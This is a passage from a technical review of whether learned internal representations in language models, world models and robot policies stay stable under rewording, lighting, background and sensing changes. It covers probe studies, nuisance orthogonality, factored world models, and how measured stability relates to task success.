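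Reading a fact from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and tested them against programs that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. One program chose the move after which the model gave some illegal reply the highest probability. Against the 12 models trained on random games, it succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. Another program chose moves that would make a probe misread the board from the model's internal state. If the models relied on the board as the probe reads it, these moves should have caused more illegal replies, but the program succeeded less often than random play against all 12. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board read by the probe has no causal role in the predictions.

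### Does an encoded fact survive rewording?

Direct tests of language models' internal states are still scarce. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that existing work mainly uses paraphrases to check whether predictions stay consistent. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on sensitivity to prompts and framing has not examined whether unstable behaviour corresponds to changes in the internal representation.

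Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest direct test in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They took statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets and altered them with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish. They then trained probes to separate true from false using the internal states of ten language models. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

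For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, the AUC was at least 0.96 with the original wording. It fell as alterations made the text less probable according to the model, and translation lowered it sharply even though the translated text was no less probable. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and very slight in Gemma-3 4B. The decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set, so correct answers did not indicate a more robust internal encoding.

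Haller and colleagues trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset. This shows whether true and false statements are still separable after the alteration, but not whether the states moved. If typos shifted every state by the same large amount, a new probe would work as well as before, despite the instability. Heavy typos and translation errors can also remove meaning, which may explain some of the decline. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

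Reusing the original probe comes closer to testing stability, because it checks whether the fact is still encoded in the same way. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) did this with language models fine-tuned on wrong answers. A linear probe for honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. The AUC fell about as much when the paraphrase only replaced some words as when it came from translating the question into another language and back. Such a large drop from small changes suggests the probe relied on features of the original wording. It doesn't show that the information was gone, since a new probe might have found it. Models trained to give wrong answers also may not be typical.

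The result also depends on which layer is tested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes in early layers mostly detected whether a sentence was negated, while a direction that worked for both negated and non-negated sentences became dominant in the middle layers. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code in ways that changed how the model split it into tokens but not what the code did. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the internal states for the original and rewritten code was high in the middle layers and fell again at the last layer. Testing only the last layer would therefore underestimate the stability of the middle layers.

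Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for stable directions within a layer. They record how the state moves when they paraphrase a prompt and when they change its meaning, and summarize the two kinds of movement in matrices S_para and S_mean. They then look for directions v with a high ratio:

λ(v) = (vᵀ S_mean v) / (vᵀ S_para v)

A high λ means that changes of meaning move the state along v much more than paraphrases do. Dasgupta and colleagues report that such directions are concentrated at certain depths, and that altering the state along them changes the model's output. The method is weak when there are few paraphrases, because a state may have thousands of dimensions and a handful of paraphrases moves it in only a few of them. In all other directions the denominator is just a small added constant, as with the Mahalanobis distance when the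 lamp never changes, so a direction can look stable only because no paraphrase tested it. The directions therefore need to be checked on new paraphrases.

There is even less evidence on irrelevant context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured the angle between the directions that represent truth with and without added context. The angle narrowed in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned than when the two agreed. But context that supports or contradicts a statement is evidence about it, so a good internal state may have to change. A test of stability would need added text that doesn't affect the answer, such as a paragraph about an unrelated subject.

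## Must the state itself stay still, or only what is read from it?

If a nuisance such as a change in lighting moves the internal state only in directions that nothing downstream uses, the movement does no harm, and a test that counts it as instability raises a false alarm. An encoder could therefore store the lighting in those directions instead of ignoring it.

### Directions that nothing reads

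A reader is anything that takes the internal state as input, such as a probe, an actor, a planner or the predictor. If the state moves by d, the output of a linear reader with weights w changes by w · d. In the toy encoder (s, 3n), where s is the block's position and n represents the lamp, switching on the lamp moves the state by d = (0, 3). A reader that uses only the first number has w = (1, 0), so its output does not change.

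A planner that measures the distance between whole vectors has no such protection. As in the earlier example, if the lamp is off in the goal picture, the planner rates a misplaced block with the lamp off as closer to the goal than a correctly placed block with the lamp on. It can therefore pick the wrong plan if some plans change the lamp, for instance because the agent bumps into the switch.

Direction matters even for this planner. Suppose new lighting adds the same displacement d to the final state of every plan, while the goal's encoding g stays fixed. Plan j would otherwise end at x_j with cost C_j. Its new cost is:

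‖x_j + d − g‖² = C_j + 2d · (x_j − g) + ‖d‖²

The last term is the same for every plan, so the gap in cost between plans j and k changes by 2d · (x_j − x_k). If d is perpendicular to all the differences between the plans' final states, the plans keep the same order however large d is. A much smaller displacement along one of those differences can reverse the order of two plans with similar costs.

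This result depends on the planner's formula. Suppose a planner adds the distances to the goal at two steps instead of squaring the final distance. Plan A's distances are 0 and 2, and plan B's are both 1.1, so the planner picks A, whose total is 2 rather than 2.2. A perpendicular displacement of 3 at both steps changes the totals to 6.61 for A and 6.39 for B, so the planner picks B. The predictor can also change the choice, because it may turn a difference in lighting into a difference in predicted position a few steps later. A direction is therefore unused only if the predictor's later position estimates don't depend on it either.

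### Nuisance orthogonality

*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2026) turns the idea of harmless directions into a measurement. A world action model is a robot policy built on a pretrained image or video generator, called its backbone. Further training teaches the backbone to predict future images, and a network turns its internal features into actions. Chun and colleagues measure the backbone before this training to see whether the result indicates how well the finished policy will handle visual changes.

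Chun and colleagues take their test pairs from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It varies the tasks by changing the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting pose, wording of the instruction, light, background textures or sensor noise. Moving the target object or the arm changes the true state, so those changes cannot produce test pairs. Chun and colleagues use changes in light, background, sensor noise and camera viewpoint, which alter the picture but not the scene. These account for 5,418 of the benchmark's 10,030 task variants, according to the counts in *DIVA* (2026), a work on robot policies.

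The measurement has five steps:

1. Feed 40 clean pictures to the backbone and record the features h(x) at one layer, averaged over all positions in the picture.
2. Subtract the average of the 40 feature vectors from each. The results span at most 39 directions, which are the directions in which the clean scenes differ.
3. Feed in a changed version of one of the pictures, Tx, and compute the displacement d = h(Tx) − h(x).
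4. Project d onto the span of the clean scenes to get Pd, and compute the share of the squared displacement that falls outside the span: q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖².
5. Average q over the test pairs and the layers. Chun and colleagues used 1,200 changed pictures.

The average is called the nuisance orthogonality. It is 1 when the nuisance moves the state only in directions that do not distinguish the clean scenes, and 0 when the nuisance moves the state only in directions that do.

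Suppose the lamp is off in all the clean pictures. The encoder (s, 3n) then scores 1, because its clean states differ only in the first number and the lamp changes only the second. The encoders (s, 3000n) and (s, 0.003n) also score 1, because the score measures the direction of the lamp's effect, not its size. An encoder that outputs the single number s + 0.001n scores 0, although the lamp barely changes its output. The encoder (s + n, 3n) scores 0.9, although the lamp changes its first number by as much as the block does. If the lamp never changes the state, the score is undefined (0/0).

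The score also depends on the choice of clean pictures. If the lamp were on in half of them, the span would include the lamp's direction, and the score of (s, 3n) would drop from 1 to 0. Nuisance orthogonality therefore shows whether a change is unlike the differences between the sampled scenes, but not whether the change is irrelevant.

A high score means that a reader can ignore the nuisance, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the lamp was off throughout training, the data don't determine a linear reader's weight on the second number in (s, 3n). A penalty on large weights would push that weight to zero. Without a penalty, the weight could keep its random starting value, and the reading would shift the first time the lamp came on.

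### Nine backbones compared

Chun and colleagues compared nine backbones. The table gives averages over the four kinds of visual change. The success rates are for the finished policies, which were trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

| Backbone | Generates | Nuisance orthogonality | Success under changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | video | 0.594 | 46.5% |
| FlashMotion | video | 0.645 | 64.0% |
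| FLUX.2, without pretraining | images | 0.724 | 63.9% |
| SANA-Video | video | 0.742 | 75.4% |
| OmniGen2 | images | 0.746 | 77.3% |
| MAGI-1 | video | 0.750 | 76.2% |
| Ovis-U1 | images | 0.772 | 72.9% |
| Kiwi-Edit | video | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| FLUX.2 | images | 0.799 | 89.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.82. That is strong for a measurement made before policy training, but it is based on only nine backbones and falls to about 0.61 without the best and the worst. The correlation also varies with the kind of change: about 0.92 for background, 0.88 for camera viewpoint, 0.60 for light and 0.37 for sensor noise. Under sensor noise, MAGI-1 had the highest orthogonality, but FLUX.2 had the highest success rate, even though its orthogonality was in the middle of the group.

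All the scores are low compared with chance. In a layer with 3,000 numbers, a displacement in a random direction would score 0.987 on average, because the 39 directions that distinguish one scene from another are only 1.3 percent of the total. In the nine backbones, between 20 and 41 percent of the squared displacement fell along those directions.

Kiwi-Edit allows a closer comparison because it is Wan2.2 adapted for video editing. Its orthogonality is 0.19 higher than Wan2.2's, and its policy succeeded 30.6 percentage points more often. These differences therefore do not come from the basic network design. But training on edits may have improved the backbone in other ways, and Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their results are observational.

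A policy that starts from Wan2.2 need not be weak. *ΔWAM* (2026) also started from a Wan video model and reached 87.8 percent across all the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 51.5 percent for FastWAM, the Wan2.2 policy in the comparison above. It trains the model to predict how the future differs from the current frame, and gives extra weight to errors in the directions that change with the robot's actions. It finds these directions by running a second world model on eight slightly altered versions of each recorded action sequence. All other directions keep their ordinary weight, so the model still has to predict the rest of the scene. The model is also first trained on 100 hours of robot video, which may have changed the backbone's orthogonality, so the result does not contradict the correlation, but it does show that the original backbone's score is not enough to predict how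 robust the policy will be.

### What policy training did to the displacements

Chun and colleagues then asked whether policy training reduces the displacements. They used two measures, one for the part inside the span of clean scenes and one for the part outside it:

inside = (1/r) Σ (v_k · d)² / λ_k

outside = ‖d − Pd‖² / Σ λ_k

Here v_k is one of the r directions in the span, and λ_k is the variance of the clean states along it. Both measures therefore compare the displacement with the spread of the clean scenes. Chun and colleagues call a decrease after policy training "nuisance suppression".

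In FLUX.2, both measures fell for every kind of change. In Wan2.2, the drops were weaker and less consistent, and some kinds of change produced none. The more robust policy thus showed more suppression, but this compares only two policies, each at one layer.

The states moved more after policy training, despite the suppression. In a separate test, Chun and colleagues moved the camera through 64 angles around each of ten scenes. After training, the displacement in FLUX.2 was 2.73 times as large inside the span and 2.48 times as large outside it, while the variance between clean scenes was 13.4 times as large. In Wan2.2, the displacements were 5.63 and 3.18 times as large, and the variance was 4.42 times as large. Judged by raw distance, both policies became less stable. FLUX.2's policy did better because training moved different scenes much further apart, which made the camera's effect relatively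 small.

This weakens the case for requiring the state to stay still in an absolute sense. But it doesn't show that displacements outside the span are harmless, because FLUX.2 also had the higher success rate and the stronger suppression inside the span.

### Keeping the nuisance in a separate part

A designer can assign a nuisance its own part of the state instead of hoping that it falls in an unused direction. In FactorWorld, Shi and colleagues divide the state into three parts of 64 numbers each, one each for the fixed scene, the agent, and other moving objects.

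In LeWM's undivided state, the ball in MiniGrid caused 38 percent as much variation as the agent, and other traffic in CARLA caused 9 percent as much as the agent's car. A learned projection onto the information about the agent cut these figures to 2.2 and 1.2 percent, but it also reduced the response to the agent in MiniGrid by more than two thirds.

FactorWorld's full method keeps LeWM's encoder frozen. It subtracts an estimate of the fixed scene from the state, then uses two small networks to extract the agent part and the external part from what remains. Training penalizes each part for responding to the other's motion, both on average and in the worst case, and requires each to retain its own object's position and movement. The NOR is the average movement that the wrong factor causes in a part, relative to the movement caused by the right one. In MiniGrid, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for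 the agent part and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the external part.

The separation was incomplete. A linear probe given the agent's true state and the scene part predicted the ball's state with 13.7 percent less error when it also received the agent part.

Byrd and colleagues build the separation into the predictor as well. In CF-JEPA, 128 of the state's 192 numbers represent what the agent controls, and the other 64 represent everything else. Each part has its own predictor, and only the controllable part's predictor receives the action. Training rewards the model when the agent's action can be inferred from the controllable part and penalizes it when the action can be inferred from the other part. The planner measures distance using only the controllable part. Nuisance information in the other part therefore cannot affect the controllable part's forecast or the planner's distance, but the encoder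 can still put some of that information in the controllable part.

Byrd and colleagues tested CF-JEPA with coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the picture, where they did not cover the task. The table compares it with LeWM and with SMWM, which trains its whole state so that the action can be read from it. For the rectangle tests, all three models had trained on pictures with rectangles.

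| Task | Clean: LeWM | Clean: SMWM | Clean: CF-JEPA | Two rectangles: LeWM | Two rectangles: SMWM | Two rectangles: CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 66% | 61% | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 96% | 83% | 78% | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube | 74% | 84% | 81% | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| TwoRoom | 87% | 99% | 95% | 33% | 98% | 95% |

With two rectangles, CF-JEPA did much better than LeWM on every task, but better than SMWM only on Reacher. Most of its gain over LeWM on the other tasks therefore seems to come from learning to infer actions, which SMWM also does, rather than from the separation. The separation helped more when there were more rectangles. With 64 on Push-T, SMWM succeeded 27 percent of the time and CF-JEPA 57 percent, and with 32 on TwoRoom, SMWM succeeded 46 percent of the time and CF-JEPA 82 percent.

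The Cube results provide little evidence about the stability of the current state. Byrd and colleagues found that success on Cube did not change even when they moved the robot out of the image. The actions directly specify where the gripper should go, so the planner needs only a usable encoding of the goal.

CF-JEPA's results on clean Push-T show that dividing the state can lower performance. Its success rate was 18 points below LeWM's and 9 points below its own with rectangles. Byrd and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces both parts of the state to store information. Clean Push-T has nothing uncontrollable to store, so useful information may end up in the part that the planner ignores. Their probes support this. When the model was trained with rectangles, probes of the controllable part explained 7 percentage points more of the variance in the block's angle and 10 more in its position.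 That model also succeeded 87 percent of the time in clean scenes, so the rectangles had improved the division rather than just the test conditions.

### When the reader does not use the division

Dividing the state helps only if the components that read it use only the parts intended for them. CausalDreamer, a world model by Jha and colleagues, divides its state into four groups of numbers, two of which supply a reward predictor during training. To test this division, they rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds. On two tasks, 79 and 74 percent of the resulting change fell in the two groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44 and 46 percent in the matching half of the original representation. Like nuisance orthogonality, these shares measure where the change occurred but not how large it was.

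When CausalDreamer plans, however, a different reward predictor scores the rollouts, and it can use all four groups. The predictor of future states also mixes them. A background change can therefore affect the choice of plan even if it alters only the groups meant to be irrelevant.

CausalDreamer did plan better than the model it started from. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, it scored 0.175 on one task and 0.316 on the other with a changed background, compared with 0.088 and 0.087 for the original model. But it already led by 0.172 to 0.120 and by 0.237 to 0.067 with the ordinary background, so most of its advantage was present before the background changed. Each score comes from 20 episodes, and Jha and colleagues did no significance tests.

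*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between what a state stores and how it is used. The paper's model, TC-WM, compresses DINOv2's features and ties one part of the state to the robot's physical measurements, such as its joint positions. The other part can hold the appearance of objects and the background. Under the paper's assumptions, the first part recovers the physical variables up to a linear transformation and a constant. But TC-WM's goal-reaching planner measures distance over the whole state, including any background information in the second part.

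### A stable distance that does not measure progress

Even a planner that uses only the stable part can fail. In an early MiniGrid experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the agent's state, the goal image and 300 candidate plans the same and changed only the external object. They compared how consistently four scores ranked the plans, then ran 50 episodes with each score in a separate test.

| What the planner scores | Same first action chosen | Pairs of plans that swap order | Goals reached |
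|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the full state | 40% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Distance in the projected state | 90% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Projected distance plus estimated position | 72% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Estimated position only | 62% | 7.8% | 22% |

The projection made the planner's choices far more consistent but did not visibly improve its success. The planner reached 6 goals with the projection and 10 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

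Shi and colleagues explain that a planner can consistently prefer an action that makes little progress. In one of their examples, the agent and the goal are on the same row, four cells apart, with walls between them. The best first move starts the route around the walls and increases the straight-line distance from 4 to √17 (about 4.1) cells. Even if the internal state recorded only the agent's position, and recorded it perfectly, this move would still score worse.

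Their solution is to change how the state is read. Small networks predict the agent's position and direction, the goal's location and the walls from the full state. In a step they call routing, the agent part corrects the first of these predictions, and all three parts correct the others. The planner then searches for a short path on the predicted map and replans after every move.

This planner reached 78.8 percent of the goals with LeWM's full, unseparated state, while a CEM search using the same state reached 13.6 percent. Routing raised the planner's result to 82.4 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.6 to 7.8 points, so the true gain may be zero. With only the agent part of the state, the planner reached 75.3 percent.

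The rise from 13.6 to 78.8 percent is strong evidence that an unstable state can support good planning with a suitable reader. But the new planner also learned from 98,000 labelled pictures and kept track of earlier observations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the reader.

### Known and unknown readers

The case for separate storage is that information irrelevant to one task may matter for another. If a car must first locate itself and later avoid traffic, a model with a separate traffic part needs only a new reader for the second task. Toso and colleagues' JEPA-Bisim instead trains the whole state to ignore the background, and a later reader can't recover what the encoder has discarded.

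FactorWorld does not yet demonstrate this benefit. When Shi and colleagues replaced the external part with the one from another episode, the planner's success rate stayed at 82.4 percent. When they set the external part to zero, the rate was 81.5 percent, a difference well within the uncertainty. The planner could still see the ball through the full state, so the test shows only that the planner gained nothing measurable from the separate copy.

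Requiring the whole state to be stable has an advantage when nobody knows yet which readers will use it. If a reader's output changes by at most K times the distance between two states, then a displacement d changes that output by at most K‖d‖, whatever its direction. Keeping the displacement small therefore limits the change for every reader with a moderate K, including readers that use directions earlier ones ignored. If only the directions in current use are kept stable, a large displacement in an unused direction is harmless only as long as readers continue to ignore that direction.

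New readers may respond to the nuisance, especially if it is correlated with the true state in their training data. Suppose the lamp matches the block's position in 90 percent of frames, and a linear reader of (s, 3n) learns to predict s with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of its squared weights. The best weights are 0.49 for the first number and 0.13 for the second. Moving the block then changes the reading by 0.49, and switching the lamp changes it by 0.39. The lamp has this much influence because 3n is large, so the reader can use it with a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. With (s, 0.003n), the same training gives the lamp almost no influence, even though both encoders keep the lamp in its own direction.

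Testing only the reader's output can also mislead, because the output may be stable for the wrong reason. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had little effect on several robot policies. When they gave one of these policies, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried on with the original task. The policy was stable under rewording because it was largely ignoring the instruction.

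## Does measured stability predict performance when the input changes?

If stability matters for behaviour, measuring it should help predict which agents keep succeeding when the lighting changes or a distractor appears. A tester can check whether models with more stable states succeed more often under the same change, or whether changes that move a single model's state further harm its performance more. Most of the supporting evidence comes from comparing models and most of the contrary evidence from comparing changes, so both can be correct.

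Only some of the relevant studies measured the internal state. All but the last in this table use simulated control tasks.

| Study | What varied | Measured the state? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Right Future for Action* | Encoder used as a teacher in training | Yes | Task success |
| Toso and colleagues | Training for invariance, background | Only in a plot | Task success |
| Maes and colleagues | Distractors, colours, sizes, shapes | No | Task success, prediction error |
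| Lee and Zhang | Ten sensing faults | Yes, before and after prediction | Ranking of plans, task success |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Six kinds of visual change | No | Task success |
| Speicher and colleagues | Image alterations used in training | Yes | Classification accuracy |

### Three visual teachers

*The Right Future for Action* presents a world action model called ARPS. A small network compresses the features of a video generator into 32 vectors. The network that chooses the robot's actions gets all its visual information from these vectors. During training, the vectors are also used to predict how a frozen encoder, the teacher, will encode two later moments. The robot acts without the teacher, so the choice of teacher affects the robot's behavior only through training.

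The paper compared four versions of this design, three trained with a teacher and one without. V-JEPA 2 learned from video by predicting internal states, DINOv2 learned from still pictures, and VGGT encodes three-dimensional geometry. For each version, the paper measured how far the state moved when the picture changed, relative to the distance between different scenes. Five of the changes altered the picture itself, such as by blurring it, and two re-rendered the scene with new lighting or a new table texture. The version taught by V-JEPA 2 had the smallest shift under all seven.

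That version also succeeded most often. The table gives success rates in percent on ordinary LIBERO tasks and under several LIBERO-Plus changes, which none of the policies had seen in training.

| Teacher | Ordinary tasks | Light | Background | Sensor noise | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 97.8 |
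| DINOv2 | 98.2 | 88.2 | 44.3 | 39.7 | 27.9 | 43.5 | 71.9 |
| VGGT | 88.8 | 51.7 | 23.4 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 23.0 |
| None | 91.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 9.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 33.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2 versions, which were only one point apart on ordinary tasks but 47 points apart with new backgrounds. The paper relates the state's shift to success only for lighting and texture, and says this link does not establish a cause.

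In the last two columns, V-JEPA 2 led DINOv2 by 19 points when the starting pose changed and by 26 when the instruction was reworded. A new pose changes the true state, and rewording doesn't change the image, so these leads suggest that the models differed in something besides visual stability. V-JEPA 2's lead was much larger for changes to the background, noise and camera, so stability may explain part of the difference.

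The paper also tested whether similar states precede similar movements. For each of 256 states, it found the most similar other state and compared the robot's recorded movements over the 32 steps after each. The average cosine similarity of these movements was 0.79 with V-JEPA 2 as the teacher, 0.70 with DINOv2, 0.54 with no teacher and 0.48 with VGGT. The V-JEPA 2 state, which was the most stable, was therefore also the best at placing situations with similar futures close together.

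The paper also reports a test on 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks in which random noise was added directly to the state's 32 vectors. At the highest setting, the noise was as large as the state, which would reduce the cosine similarity between the original and noisy states to about 0.71. Success fell by 6.6 percentage points with V-JEPA 2 and 14.2 with DINOv2. It fell by only 2.5 with VGGT, but that version's success rate was already low without noise.

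This is direct evidence that moving the state can cause failures, although a very large movement caused fairly few. The noise was spread evenly over 32,768 numbers, and the action network may partly average it out. A new background could cause more failures with a smaller movement if it moved the state in directions that the action network relies on.

### Training a model to ignore the background

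Toso and colleagues built JEPA-Bisim by adding invariance training to DINO-WM. Its bisimulation encoder compresses each of DINOv2's patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32. They tested it in PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze to a target, and compared it with the original DINO-WM and with a DINO-WM trained with random backgrounds in 40 percent of its data.

Each figure in the table is the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

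| Model | Original background | Large colour change | Large colour gradient | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80 | 56 | 48 | 78 |
| DINO-WM with random backgrounds | 82 | 68 | 64 | 82 |
| JEPA-Bisim | 78 | 86 | 78 | 82 |

With the colour gradient, JEPA-Bisim reached 15 more goals than DINO-WM, which is unlikely to be chance. It reached only 7 more than the version trained on random backgrounds, which could be chance. The dots barely affected any of the models, so they provide little evidence.

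Training for invariance did not work with every encoder. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch instead of using DINOv2, success fell from 68 percent to 26 percent under the large colour change. With another pretrained encoder, SimDINOv2, success fell by an average of only 3 percent across the five changed conditions, but the model reached only 40 percent of its goals with the original background. A drop can be small because the model performs poorly in every condition.

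The same problem affects their Push-T results, for which both models trained on only 1,000 samples. They report the drop in each model's success rate relative to its own rate with the original background. Under a slight background change, DINO-WM's success rate fell by 21 percent, from 48 percent to 38 percent, but was still higher than JEPA-Bisim's, which stayed at 36 percent. JEPA-Bisim did better under larger changes. With moving dots, it reached 30 percent of its goals, compared with 12 percent for DINO-WM.

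Toso and colleagues examined the internal states only in a two-dimensional plot of three maze situations, each with three backgrounds. DINOv2's features for the same situation were far apart when the background differed, and JEPA-Bisim's were closer together. These results support training for invariance, but Toso and colleagues did not calculate a stability score, so the results don't show whether a model twice as stable would lose half as much performance.

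### Success as distractors are added

The *stable-worldmodel* experiments measured success and prediction error, but not how far the state moved. Maes and colleagues placed a growing number of coloured squares over the Push-T image. Every model they tested still worked with a few squares, but success fell rapidly as they added more. The squares can cover the block or the agent, so some of the decline may come from missing information rather than an unstable state.

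They also changed one property at a time, starting from recordings of random behaviour. Without changes, LeWM and PLDM each reached 50.8 percent of their goals and DINO-WM reached 20.0 percent. With a new background colour, LeWM and PLDM each reached 6 percent and DINO-WM reached 10 percent. DINO-WM's success rate fell by the fewest percentage points, but it was also the lowest to begin with.

LeWM's success stayed high with white and greenish backgrounds but collapsed with strong red, blue or purple ones. These backgrounds would be a good test of whether stability predicts performance. If it does, LeWM's state should move much less with a green background than with a purple one of the same colour intensity.

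### Ten sensing faults in one model

Lee and Zhang provide the most detailed contrary evidence, because they followed each fault from the encoder to the outcome. They used DINO-WM on 50 tasks in which a simulated robot arm has to move a drawer to a goal position. They took four measurements:

1. How far the fault moves the encoded observations, divided by the distance that the state normally moves in one step.
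2. What share of the initial difference remains after five predicted steps under the same actions.
3. Where the best plan from the clean input ranks among the same 300 candidates when the planner uses the faulty input.
4. Whether the robot reaches the goal when it plans from the faulty input.

The table shows the first three measurements for five of the faults.

| Fault | Shift at the encoder, in normal steps | Share remaining after prediction | Median rank of the clean input's best plan |
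|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 1.384 | 5.4% | 1 |
| Overexposure | 2.224 | 8.3% | 1 |
| Random frame loss | 0.463 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Older frame replaced | 0.790 | 3.7% | 1 |
| Latest frame replaced | 0.792 | 57.1% | 19 |

Low light shifted the encoded observations much more than replacing the latest frame did, but prediction removed nearly all of the low-light shift. In most tasks, the best plan from the clean input was still the best in low light. When the latest frame was replaced, most of the shift remained after prediction, and the best plan from the clean input typically fell to 19th place.

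Replacing an older frame moved the encoded observations almost exactly as far as replacing the latest one, but the consequences were very different. A tester who measured only encoder distance would have rated the two faults equally serious. ACPC compares whole rollouts and is meant to detect this kind of difference.

Comparing rollouts would still not have predicted task success. With a ten-step delay, 70.5 percent of the initial difference remained after prediction, and the best clean plan fell to a median rank of 89.5, compared with about 150 for a random order. Yet the robot reached 66 percent of its goals, compared with 60 percent without any disturbance. With a five-step delay, the best clean plan had a median rank of 32, and the robot again reached 66 percent of its goals. Low light and overexposure hardly changed the ranking, but success fell to 52 and 50 percent.

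Lee and Zhang warn against drawing strong conclusions from these success rates. For every fault, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in success included zero. The data therefore don't show that delays helped, that low light hurt, or that any fault was harmless.

Across the five visual faults combined, 32 of the 150 attempts that had succeeded with clean input failed, and 15 of the 100 that had failed with clean input succeeded. Across the five timing faults, 4 of the 150 failed and 13 of the 100 succeeded. The visual faults therefore seem to have done more harm, even though the delays disturbed the planner's ranking far more. Every fault was tested on the same 50 tasks, so these attempts are not independent.

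Old or missing frames seem unlikely to have turned 13 failures into successes. Chance in the planner's random search is a likely explanation, and repeating the clean runs could test it.

The pooled counts also show that 50 tasks are too few to reliably detect the effect of the visual faults, which lowered success by an average of 6.8 percentage points. If tasks switch between success and failure as often as they did in the pooled counts, a 95 percent confidence interval from 50 tasks extends about 12 points in each direction. A study would need roughly 300 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6.8-point loss.

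### The cube task

Lee and Zhang repeated three of the faults on a task in which the robot moves a cube, using both DINO-WM and LeWM. They included only tasks that each model had solved with clean input.

| Model | Fault | Shift at the encoder | Share remaining | Median rank | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Low light | 2.46 | 22.8% | 2 | 8 of 17 |
| DINO-WM | Motion blur | 4.69 | 10.4% | 3 | 14 of 17 |
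| DINO-WM | Ten-step delay | 1.88 | 94.7% | 93.5 | 14 of 17 |
| LeWM | Low light | 7.13 | 84.6% | 93 | 2 of 15 |
| LeWM | Motion blur | 0.142 | 95.4% | 2 | 11 of 15 |
| LeWM | Ten-step delay | 3.95 | 99.0% | 157 | 12 of 15 |

LeWM's results partly support using stability to predict performance. Low light moved its state the furthest and left it with two successes, while blur barely moved its state and left it with eleven. But in DINO-WM, blur moved the state almost twice as far as low light and harmed performance less.

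The delayed frames reached LeWM's planner in only five of the 15 tasks. The robot succeeded in two of those five and in all of the other 10, so the delay looks harmless when all 15 are counted together. When only those five are counted, the three faults rank in the same order by encoder shift as by harm. Five tasks are very few, but they show how an average over all tasks can hide the effect of a fault.

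For DINO-WM, the delay reached the planner in 12 tasks, and the robot still succeeded in 9. So a badly disturbed ranking usually did not prevent success in this model. Lee and Zhang suggest three possible reasons: the shift may not have removed information the task needed, different actions can reach the same goal, and replanning may correct early mistakes. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

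### The size of the change in the picture

Larger changes in the picture don't always do more harm, so a tester can't rely on their size instead of measuring the state. In Srivastava and colleagues' simulated houses, a new goal object barely changed the colours but made PPO perform much worse.

Across all the altered houses, however, the size of the colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the loss of success averaged over eight types of agent, some with world models and some without. Much of this correlation came from repainting the walls, floors and ceilings, which caused most of the largest colour shifts and lowered average success from 94 to 66 percent. Among houses altered without repainting, the correlation was only 0.37, and among repainted houses it was 0.11.

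Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel did better, with an overall correlation of 0.86. Unlike a colour distribution, this measurement retains some information about where the picture changed, but it can't show whether the changed pixels belong to the goal or to a vase that the agent can ignore.

Changes of similar size can also have different effects. A new sky and new lighting shifted the colours by about the same amount, but the sky lowered PPO's success to 75 percent and the lighting did not lower it. The agent's internal state may have changed more in one case than in the other, but the study measured only behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues say the next step is to compare internal states at the same positions.

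The results also show that a tester can't reliably predict the loss from several changes at once by adding up the losses from each change alone. For PPO, the losses from five single changes add up to 94 percentage points, but the loss from all five together was 64. For TD-MPC2, the separate losses add up to 34 points, but the combined loss was 45. Even a stability score that perfectly predicted the harm from each change might therefore fail to predict the harm from a combination.

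The repainting can also remove useful information. An agent that trains in one house can use the colour of a particular wall to work out where it is, so after repainting it has lost that clue as well as facing an unfamiliar colour.

### Invariance and transfer in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers allows a cleaner comparison, because Speicher and colleagues controlled which invariances their networks learned. They made small pictures by altering a photograph of one of 61 objects and pasting it onto a nature scene. They used 18 kinds of alteration, including rotation, blur and changes of hue.

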